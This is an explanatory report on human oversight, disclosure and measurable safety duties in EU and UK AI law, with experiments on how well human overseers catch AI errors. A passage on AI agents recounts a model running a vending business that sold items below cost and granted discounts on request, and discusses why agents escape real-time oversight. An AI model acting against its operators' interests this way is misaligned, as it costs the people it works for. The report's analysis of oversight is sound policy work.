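# Human oversight, transparency duties and measurable safety standards in national AI laws

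## Three kinds of legal requirement and how a regulator checks them

Lawmakers who want people to be able to trust artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly used three kinds of legal requirement. They can require that a person is able to oversee an AI system. They can require the company that builds or uses the system to disclose certain facts about it. Or they can require evidence, usually a test result or compliance with a technical standard, that the system is safe or accurate enough. The European Union, the United Kingdom, China, South Korea and the United States use quite different mixes of these requirements.

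For example, a bank might use an AI system that takes a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a score for the chance of repayment. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes all three kinds of requirement on such a system, although EU legislators have postponed them until December 2027.

The bank needs someone, such as a loan officer, who can overrule the score. The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* puts part of this duty on the system's developer, who must build it so that the officer can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The developer must also help the officer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. *Article 26* puts the rest of the duty on the bank, which must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. A junior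 officer who needs a manager's signature for every departure from the score would hardly have that authority.

The bank must also tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. An applicant harmed by the decision can then ask, under *Article 86*, for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU data-protection law already gives people a similar right. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the case of an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law grants the same right, so it will probably matter most when a loan officer makes the decision after consulting the score, since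 the data-protection rule concerns automated decisions.

Another requirement concerns the error rate. Article 9 obliges the developer to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and Article 15 obliges the developer to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Neither article contains a number, and a duty to declare accuracy settles little until somebody decides which errors count. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 past borrowers failed to repay. A system that predicts repayment for everybody has an error rate of only 5%, but it is useless because it identifies no defaulters. Another system identifies 300 of the 500 defaulters but wrongly flags 400 people who did repay. It makes 600 errors (200 missed defaulters and 400 false alarms), an error rate of 6%. Most banks would still prefer the second system, since a default usually costs far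 more than a lost customer, but the 400 creditworthy people it would turn away would not.

*Human oversight* is an arrangement in which a named person can understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. A *transparency duty* is a legal duty to disclose something about the system to its users, the people it affects, the public or a regulator. A *measurable safety requirement* is one where compliance depends on a test result, a metric, a threshold or a technical standard. These categories overlap in practice. For example, a lending system's declared error rate is both a disclosure and a measurement, and a loan officer who has never seen it is poorly equipped to oversee the system.

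The aim behind these requirements, "trustworthy AI", comes largely from two 2019 documents. In April, an expert group set up by the European Commission presented the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which call for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust and set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency, and technical robustness and safety. In May, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, whose five principles cover much of the same ground. G20 leaders welcomed a version of these principles a month later. None of this was binding on companies, and the expert group's 2020 follow-up was a checklist for self-assessment. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, turned the general call for oversight into an obligation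 that a particular company must meet before the sale and that an authority can enforce. In 2024, the OECD added to its principles that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act regulates AI systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. It sorts systems into four levels. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk systems are legal but subject to most of the duties. The third level includes systems that generate images or text, and their makers and users mainly have to be open about what the systems are. The Act leaves all other systems largely unregulated.

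*Article 6* sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. The first applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU laws already regulate and that an outside body must assess before sale. The second applies when the system is intended for a sensitive use listed in *Annex III*, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. The list, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their data to evaluate personal aspects such as their economic situation, is always high-risk, and it seems hard to produce a credit score without doing that.

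Most duties fall on one of two parties. The *provider* develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses it in a professional capacity. A bank that buys its scoring system from a software firm is a deployer, and the firm is the provider. A bank that builds its own is both, since Article 3 defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for one's own use.

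The Act has a separate chapter on *general-purpose AI models*, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Companies that make the most capable models have further duties because those models' failures could spread widely, which the Act calls systemic risk. If the software firm builds its loan tool on another company's language model, the firm is responsible for the tool and the other company for the model.

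### Process, design and outcome rules

A rule on oversight, disclosure or safety can govern what a company does, what its product contains, or how the product performs. What a regulator can prove depends on which of these the rule governs.

A process rule requires a company to carry out an activity, such as keeping a plan. The clearest example in the Act is Article 9, which requires the provider, throughout the system's life, to identify and estimate its foreseeable risks, reassess them as data arrive from real use, and adopt measures against them. The evidence is mostly documents, such as risk registers, test plans and dated reviews. Good records can prove that the company did this work, but not that it did it well. Article 9 also allows any remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable", and the provider initially makes that judgement.

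A design rule requires a system to have a particular feature, such as Article 14's stop button. An inspector can check the button by pressing it and seeing whether the system stops in a safe state. This test doesn't show whether a loan officer ever uses the power to overrule the system's score. The bank's records may help a little, but if officers departed from the score in 3 cases out of 10,000, an inspector couldn't tell from the count alone whether the score is excellent or the oversight is nominal.

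An outcome rule sets a result, such as an error rate below 5%, and lets the company choose how to reach it. Only measurement can prove compliance, first on test cases and later on real ones. Where good measurements exist, this is probably the strongest kind of rule. For loans, however, a bank can measure only some of its errors. It finds out which borrowers defaulted, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't count wrongful refusals.

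The AI Act contains fewer outcome rules than one might expect. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the provider initially chooses the figure. *Article 15*, a guide to showing compliance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, contains yes-or-no items on whether the company has documented the system's accuracy and error rates and whether it has completed and recorded its robustness tests. A provider could answer yes to both with a mediocre system. Checked this way, the accuracy requirement works as a process rule, although it reads like an outcome rule. The oversight requirement is even further from an outcome rule, since the Act requires a way to overrule the system's score and a competent person to use it, but doesn't set the share of errors that this person must catch.

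### Ways of checking

Verification means checking that a company meets a requirement, using evidence that does not rest on the company's word alone. The most common procedure in the AI Act does not meet that standard. Before a provider sells a high-risk system, it must go through a *conformity assessment*, which establishes whether the system meets the law. For nearly all the listed uses, including credit scoring, *Article 43* prescribes internal control, in which the provider assesses itself. *Annex VI*, in SpringLex's edition of the Act, gives the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then declares that the system conforms. Self-declaration is cheap and quick, and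 it forces a company to make written claims that others can later hold against it.

The regulator is usually a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that polices products already on sale. Under Article 74, providers must give it full access to their documentation and to their training and testing data sets where it needs them for its task. For a bank's credit score, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, which already knows the bank and has other ways to make it cooperate. Deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months, though banks keep them under the record-keeping rules of financial law. Requesting documents is a real check only if the authority does it and has staff who can understand them, and even then the documents show only what the company chose to record.

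In an outside audit, an independent body assesses the system before it reaches the public, which no other check here guarantees. The Act calls this a *notified body*, meaning a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved for the purpose. Makers of many regulated products must use one, as must providers of some biometric systems where there are no harmonised standards (European technical standards with legal effect under the Act) for them to follow. The company pays the notified body to assess its system.

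Authorities can also do their own testing. The EU's general law on market surveillance allows them to inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a false identity and take them apart, and Article 74 lets them use these powers remotely on AI systems. For the credit score, a supervisor might submit several thousand invented applications that differ only in the applicant's postcode and compare the results. Source code is harder to get, because the authority must show that it needs the code to judge conformity and that testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the duties on credit scoring take effect.

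The last kind of check is an investigation after something has gone wrong. *Article 73* gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder later study of the causes. The process is much like that after an industrial accident, and it suits harms that people notice. A breach of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, so a credit score that discriminates unlawfully should trigger a report. But each refused applicant sees only their own refusal. Someone would have to compare thousands of refusals to see the pattern, and the bank is best placed to do that.

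### Why a large model is hard to inspect

All these checks are older than AI, and they work fairly well on lifts. An engineer can understand a lift's design from the drawings, calculate the load on each cable and then test the cables by loading the car with weights. Cables that hold 1,000 kilograms will also hold 500. Ordinary software is more intricate, but a person wrote its rules. If a program rejects applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, an inspector can find the line of code that does this. Anyone who knows some statistics can also read a simple scoring formula with twenty or thirty weights.

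A large AI model has no such line. Its behaviour comes from *parameters*, numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit the examples. Large language models have billions of them. Reading a single billion at one per second would take almost 32 years and reveal very little, because a parameter generally means nothing by itself. The output depends on how vast numbers of them act together. The program that runs the model may be quite short and consist mainly of instructions to multiply and add, so an authority with access to the source code might learn less from it than from questioning the model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law partly on the grounds that it is often not possible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the system has treated someone unfairly.

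A regulator can test what an AI system does without knowing how it works. However, a model that handles one loan application correctly may mishandle another that differs by only a phrase, and nobody can test every possible application. Test results therefore support conclusions about cases like those tested, but much weaker conclusions about the rest.

The EU's choice of what to send to an outside examiner is a little odd, then. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists lifts among the products that need a third-party assessment, while the provider of a credit score assesses itself even if the system contains a large model. Article 43 of the Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to credit scoring and most other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

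## Human oversight duties in European Union and British law

EU and British law have two quite different ways of keeping a person in charge of an AI system. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider builds oversight controls into the system and the deployer assigns people to use them. Data-protection law, in both the EU and the UK, gives people affected by a decision the right to ask for a human to review it. Both approaches can apply to the same loan refusal, but they have different weaknesses. The AI Act's controls do little if the loan officer never uses them, and the right to review helps only applicants who know about it and ask for it.

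### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The amendments of July 2026 delayed this duty without softening it, since the article keeps its original wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law. Providers may build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do.

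Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limits and monitoring it for anomalies. A loan officer, for example, would need to know that the developer had trained the system on very few self-employed people, and would need a way to notice that refusals had doubled since Monday. Much of this knowledge has to come from the instructions for use, where the provider must describe the system's performance on specific groups "when appropriate".

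Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest demand, because experiments have found that overseers can know about the bias and still give in to it.

Under point (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows 90, the loan officer has to know whether this means a 90% chance of repayment or a score better than 90% of applicants. Where 95% of borrowers repay, a 90% chance is worse than average, while the 90th percentile is well above average.

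Point (d) covers the power not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An officer who disregards a score decides as if it did not exist. One who overrides a refusal by the system replaces it with an approval. Reversing an output means undoing an effect it has already had, for example by reopening a frozen account.

Point (e) is the power to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. This is easy for a credit-scoring system, because applications can wait for a human, but much harder for a system that controls a moving machine.

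Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers judge independently and each wrongly accepts one false match in five, both will accept the same false match only one time in 25. If one sees the other's verdict before deciding, the rate could stay close to one in five. Under Article 12, the system's logs must identify the people who did the checking, which gives inspectors a record to examine.

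However, the two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and in these areas a false match can lead to someone being detained. The police still may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people from earlier recordings.

### What the deployer owes

Article 26 requires the bank to give its overseers "the necessary support" as well as competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for a review. An officer who reviews 200 applications in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

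The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch Human Oversight* (2025) lists sufficient time for review and fair working conditions among the measures that make oversight effective. It also identifies two assumptions that organisations tend to make, that operators are able to do the task and that they will have "fitting intentions". The second may not hold for an officer paid on commission, who has a reason to overrule refusals but not approvals. The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats human oversight as one of several controls that an organisation should have in place.

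Lawyers disagree about whether a deployer must carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the deployer need not, because the general duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and the duty to monitor is passive.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a provider's instructions to include the human oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers, such as banks, to follow those instructions. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording seems to let a bank choose how to implement the measures but gives it little choice about whether to do so. Banks that use AI to score credit must also assess the effects on fundamental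 rights, describe in that assessment how they implement the measures, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. No court has ruled on the point, however, and vague instructions from the provider would leave the bank's duty unclear.

### The right to human review in the GDPR

The other, older design is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which has applied since 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention,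 express their point of view and contest the decision.

The article's scope depends heavily on the word "solely". If any human signature were enough, a bank could avoid the article by having an officer click "confirm" under every score. The EU's data-protection authorities ruled out the simplest form of this evasion in 2018, when they issued guidelines requiring the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

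The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a person a loan, that person asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the weights of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender made decisions.

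The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had produced the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

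Under this ruling, having a loan officer make the final decision does not take the score outside Article 22 if the officer nearly always follows it. How often officers depart from the score therefore matters legally, even though it is a poor measure of the quality of their oversight. A bank whose officers depart from an outside agency's score in 3 cases out of 10,000 surely draws strongly on it, while one whose officers depart from it in a quarter of cases may not. The court set no figure between the two.

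In February 2025 the same court decided the case of the Austrian mobile operator, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which concerned what an applicant can demand to know. The contract at stake cost €10 a month. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

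A company can produce this kind of explanation even for a model that nobody understands. It alters one input at a time, runs the model again and notes when the answer changes. The difficulty is that many alterations may change the answer, and the company chooses which to report. For example, an applicant might have passed with €300 less debt, or with two more years at the same address. Either explanation would still give the applicant something to dispute, for instance if the company had the wrong address history.

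### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

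A British company may now fully automate most significant decisions about people. It must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. To automate decisions using sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, the company still needs the person's explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest linked to a contract or a law.

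These rules apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Parallel rules for the police use the same test but cover only decisions with adverse effects (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018). The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

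The statute does not define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator's draft guidance from March, gives five criteria. The reviewer should consider the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also take place before the company applies the decision to the person affected, and designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement.

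The ICO's guidance gives two examples. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. In the other, a bank's system raises customers' credit limits automatically, and a person reviews a case only if the customer complains. The ICO considers this solely automated.

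British law thus treats human involvement differently from the AI Act, which requires oversight of every high-risk system. In Britain, human review takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, provided the review is more than nominal. A lender with 10,000 applications can pay for 10,000 proper reviews, or automate every decision and offer a review to anyone who objects. The second option will usually be cheaper. If 1,000 people are refused and 20 object, the reviewer never sees the other 980 refusals or any of the loans that the system wrongly approved.

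Companies also have to classify themselves, and there are signs that they do it badly. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, only 1% of British businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead. In a survey it cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, and 67% reported significant checking.

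The ICO reached a less reassuring conclusion after speaking to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*. The sample is small, and the survey was not specifically about recruitment. But the ICO asked about actual practice, whereas a company that says it "checks" outputs could mean anything from a full review to a glance.

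None of the five criteria is binding yet. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says the final guidance is expected later in 2026. The ICO must then write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform that code.

### The draft European standard

The EU is trying to define effective oversight in a technical standard, prEN 18229-3. If the Commission accepts it as a harmonised standard, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the parts of Article 14 it covers. The standard is written mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will affect a bank that buys its scoring system largely through the provider's instructions.

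The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing a system to a safe state. It groups oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention when an alert sounds, and review after the event. Providers would also have to consider how quickly an overseer must react and whether overseers face overload or conflict. The German standards institute, DIN, sells the draft from €105.20 and publishes its table of contents for free.

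Two of the headings go beyond the wording of Article 14. One is "Testing for automation bias", but the Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias. The other covers mechanisms to keep the reviewers of a biometric match independent of each other. Without such mechanisms, the two-person rule might achieve little.

The standard is late. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) in December 2025 to help companies in the meantime. The plan then was still for a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but oversight now has its own part. DIN published the draft of that part on 7 August 2026 and took public comments in Germany until 7 October. DIN still listed it as a draft in mid-November, so complying with it does not currently give a presumption of conformity.

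Comments from the enquiry may not improve the first edition much. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the final vote on an AI standard if the enquiry is positive, and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use it for human oversight, companies will get a standard sooner, but it will still contain any errors that people reported during the enquiry.

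### AI agents and the overseer's view

Article 14 suits a system that produces a score for a person to use. An AI agent, by contrast, pursues a goal over many steps, using other software and with little supervision. A lending agent might fetch an applicant's bank records, contact the employer, work out terms and send an offer. If the agent took 20 actions for each of 10,000 applications, an officer who spent 30 seconds checking each action would need almost 1,700 hours, or more than 40 working weeks.

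Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the five abilities assume that a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or undo what it does. They doubt that either assumption holds for agents, which may act too fast and on too large a scale, particularly when several interact. An emergency switch that shuts an agent down on certain events works only if somebody has specified those events in advance, and agents often meet situations that nobody foresaw. Undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has, for example, disclosed a secret. Providers who build agents on another company's model also face a problem, because the Act does not require the model's maker to disclose enough for close oversight.

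Their opening example is a vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run in an office. Claude found suppliers for drinks that the staff wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. Somebody checking a single discount might well have let it pass, because the problem was visible only over many sales. The stakes were trivial, and Article 14 would not have applied because a vending machine is not a high-risk system. If an agent handled loans in this way, the stakes would be higher and Article 14 might apply.

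But Article 14 is more flexible than the argument suggests. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the provider must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". These terms do not oblige an officer to watch all 200,000 actions. The provider could require approval for only the few important ones, such as sending a binding offer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. A lending agent that technically cannot offer more than €5,000 stays within that limit however fast it works. The draft standard has a heading for the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so its drafters evidently expect that nobody will be able to stop some systems in time.

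This answers part of the objection, but built-in limits, like an automatic emergency switch, only work if somebody knows beforehand which actions are dangerous. Reviewing an agent's work afterwards helps with a loan that the bank can still cancel, but much less with a secret that has already leaked.

The scope of "appropriate and proportionate" is also uncertain. The phrase qualifies the five abilities, but it does not appear in the opening requirement that people can effectively oversee the system. A provider that cannot find any effective way to oversee a lending agent is therefore probably barred from selling it for lending. Gardhouse and colleagues present the mismatch as a defect in the law, but a legislator might be content with a rule that keeps such agents out of high-risk uses. However, the provider usually makes this judgement about its own product. Close oversight removes much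 of the benefit of an agent, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so a provider has a commercial reason to find that very little oversight is proportionate.

### Can a regulator verify the power to override?

A human's mere presence does not satisfy Article 14, so even with a simple credit score, a regulator must find out whether the bank's officer could really overrule it. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also say that a provider cannot escape the high-risk category by adding a person who is unable to overturn the output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that an officer's ability to overrule a score is close to impossible to observe. A regulator can see only that the bank assigned someone and trained them. Bauer adds that the ability decays when the system is good, presumably because an officer who meets one bad score in a thousand gets little practice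 at spotting them.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, gives this claim only a paragraph before presenting a mathematical model of a possible remedy, in which providers promise to pay if their human fallback fails. Bauer's evidence is a study of 40 clinicians in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This supports the view that training records are a poor guide to performance. But the researchers got the figure by measuring how people performed with the system, which suggests that a regulator could also have performance measured this way.

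*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists and empirical tests. A checklist is easy to use, but there is no natural limit to the items it could include, such as particular skills for the overseer or a maximum shift length. A company might also tick every item without reducing the risk.

The bank could test its human oversight by slipping 100 applications with deliberately wrong scores into an officer's queue and counting how many the officer corrects. If the officer corrects 60, the officer's true correction rate probably lies between about 50% and 70%. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, which may also keep the staff alert.

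The errors used in such a test must resemble those the system makes, but the bank may not know what those are, and officers who suspect a test may take more care than usual. The Act also does not require such a test. Bauer is therefore mostly right about what regulators will see under the present rules, but wrong to suggest that they could never see more.

### The British debate in 2026

Britain has no counterpart to Article 14. Under its data-protection law, a refused applicant can get a human reviewer, but no general law requires developers to make AI systems that a person can control. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group from both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill to fill such gaps. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wants a single independent statutory oversight body, which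 would monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions.

The committee's main complaint is that existing law deals with particular harms and sectors and does too little to prevent damage to human rights. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory powers and depends on developers' cooperation. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one they consider too dangerous.

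The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, instead called on nations on 30 November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Burnham is also concerned with a different kind of control. He warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Neither a loan officer's power to reverse a refusal nor an applicant's right to have a person reconsider the application would prevent that. Preventing it would require control over how companies develop their models, which is closer to the pre-release powers the committee demanded. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill,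 according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the government keeps to that order, British regulators will probably lack the power to test models before release for much of 2027.

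## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

Both the AI Act's oversight duty and the right to human review are based on the assumption that a competent person with the power to overrule a system will usually notice when it is wrong. The experimental evidence is mixed. In several studies the overseers missed more than half of the errors, and in some they also overruled the system when it was right. Radiologists have had much better results with AI in breast-cancer screening, but their hospitals organised the work quite differently from a bank whose loan officers approve scores one by one.

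### Lenders and recruiters with a discriminatory AI

The experiment closest to the loan example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay, so the researchers knew how each had performed. Participants' pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

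About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told the AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

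The warning seems to have had little effect, since participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Participants without AI somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI did not, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men and were also less likely to choose Italians.

Participants did not follow either AI very closely, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Bankers with the generic AI got back 109.8 units for every 100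 they lent, against 109.1 for bankers without AI, but they would have got 119.8 by always following the recommendation. That last figure probably overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers trained it on the same group of applicants and did not keep a separate test set.

The bankers therefore adopted some of the AI's bias without benefiting much from its accuracy. Real loan officers have more than six facts about an applicant and might do better. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they had no feedback on whether their decisions had been right and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. A bank could address both problems. The participants also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, which is harder to fix with training.

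### What overseers miss

Radiologists in an older experiment made the opposite mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. These figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the researchers had invented the suggestions and no hospital would knowingly buy a system that is wrong 30% of the time, but they suggest that expertise only partly protects against following wrong advice.

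The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A bank creates this kind of extra work if it requires officers to give a written justification when they depart from the score but not when they agree with it.

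*EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which researchers falsified some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos before experts reviewed the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the falsified ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

People who oversee AI agents may catch an even smaller share of errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with a team of agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. These shares are low partly because the agents caught many errors themselves. The human also noticed things the agents had missed, for example that the measurements stayed on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm. The human checked whether the results made physical sense, while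 the agents mostly looked for faults in code and logs.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which used experts doing their own kind of work. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. The studies that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker effects. Experiments with online workers therefore probably underestimate how well professional overseers catch errors, although the radiologists who followed false suggestions were also professionals.

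### When an overseer makes the results worse

An overseer who catches some errors can still do harm overall. Suppose that an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no lending decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A loan officer reviews them all, corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 4% of the correct decisions. Of the 500 errors, the officer corrects 200 and leaves 300. But the officer also spoils 380 of the 9,500 correct decisions. The final error rate is

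0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.068,

or 6.8%, which is worse than the 5% that the bank would have had without an overseer. A wrong override rate of 4% sounds small, but it applies to 19 times as many decisions as the correction rate does.

Several changes would reverse the result:

| Change, all else equal | AI's errors | Corrected | Newly introduced | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 200 | 380 | 6.8% |
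| Officer corrects 80% of errors | 500 | 400 | 380 | 4.8% |
| Officer wrongly overrides only 1% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 4.0% |
| AI errs in 10% of cases | 1,000 | 400 | 360 | 9.6% |
| Officer reviews only 2,000 doubtful cases, which contain 300 of the errors | 500 | 120 | 68 | 4.5% |

With the other numbers unchanged, the officer breaks even by correcting 76% of the errors, or by wrongly overriding about 2.1% of the correct decisions. The last row is perhaps the most useful to a bank, because the officer is no more skilled than before and does a fifth of the work. But it requires a system that can identify its own doubtful decisions.

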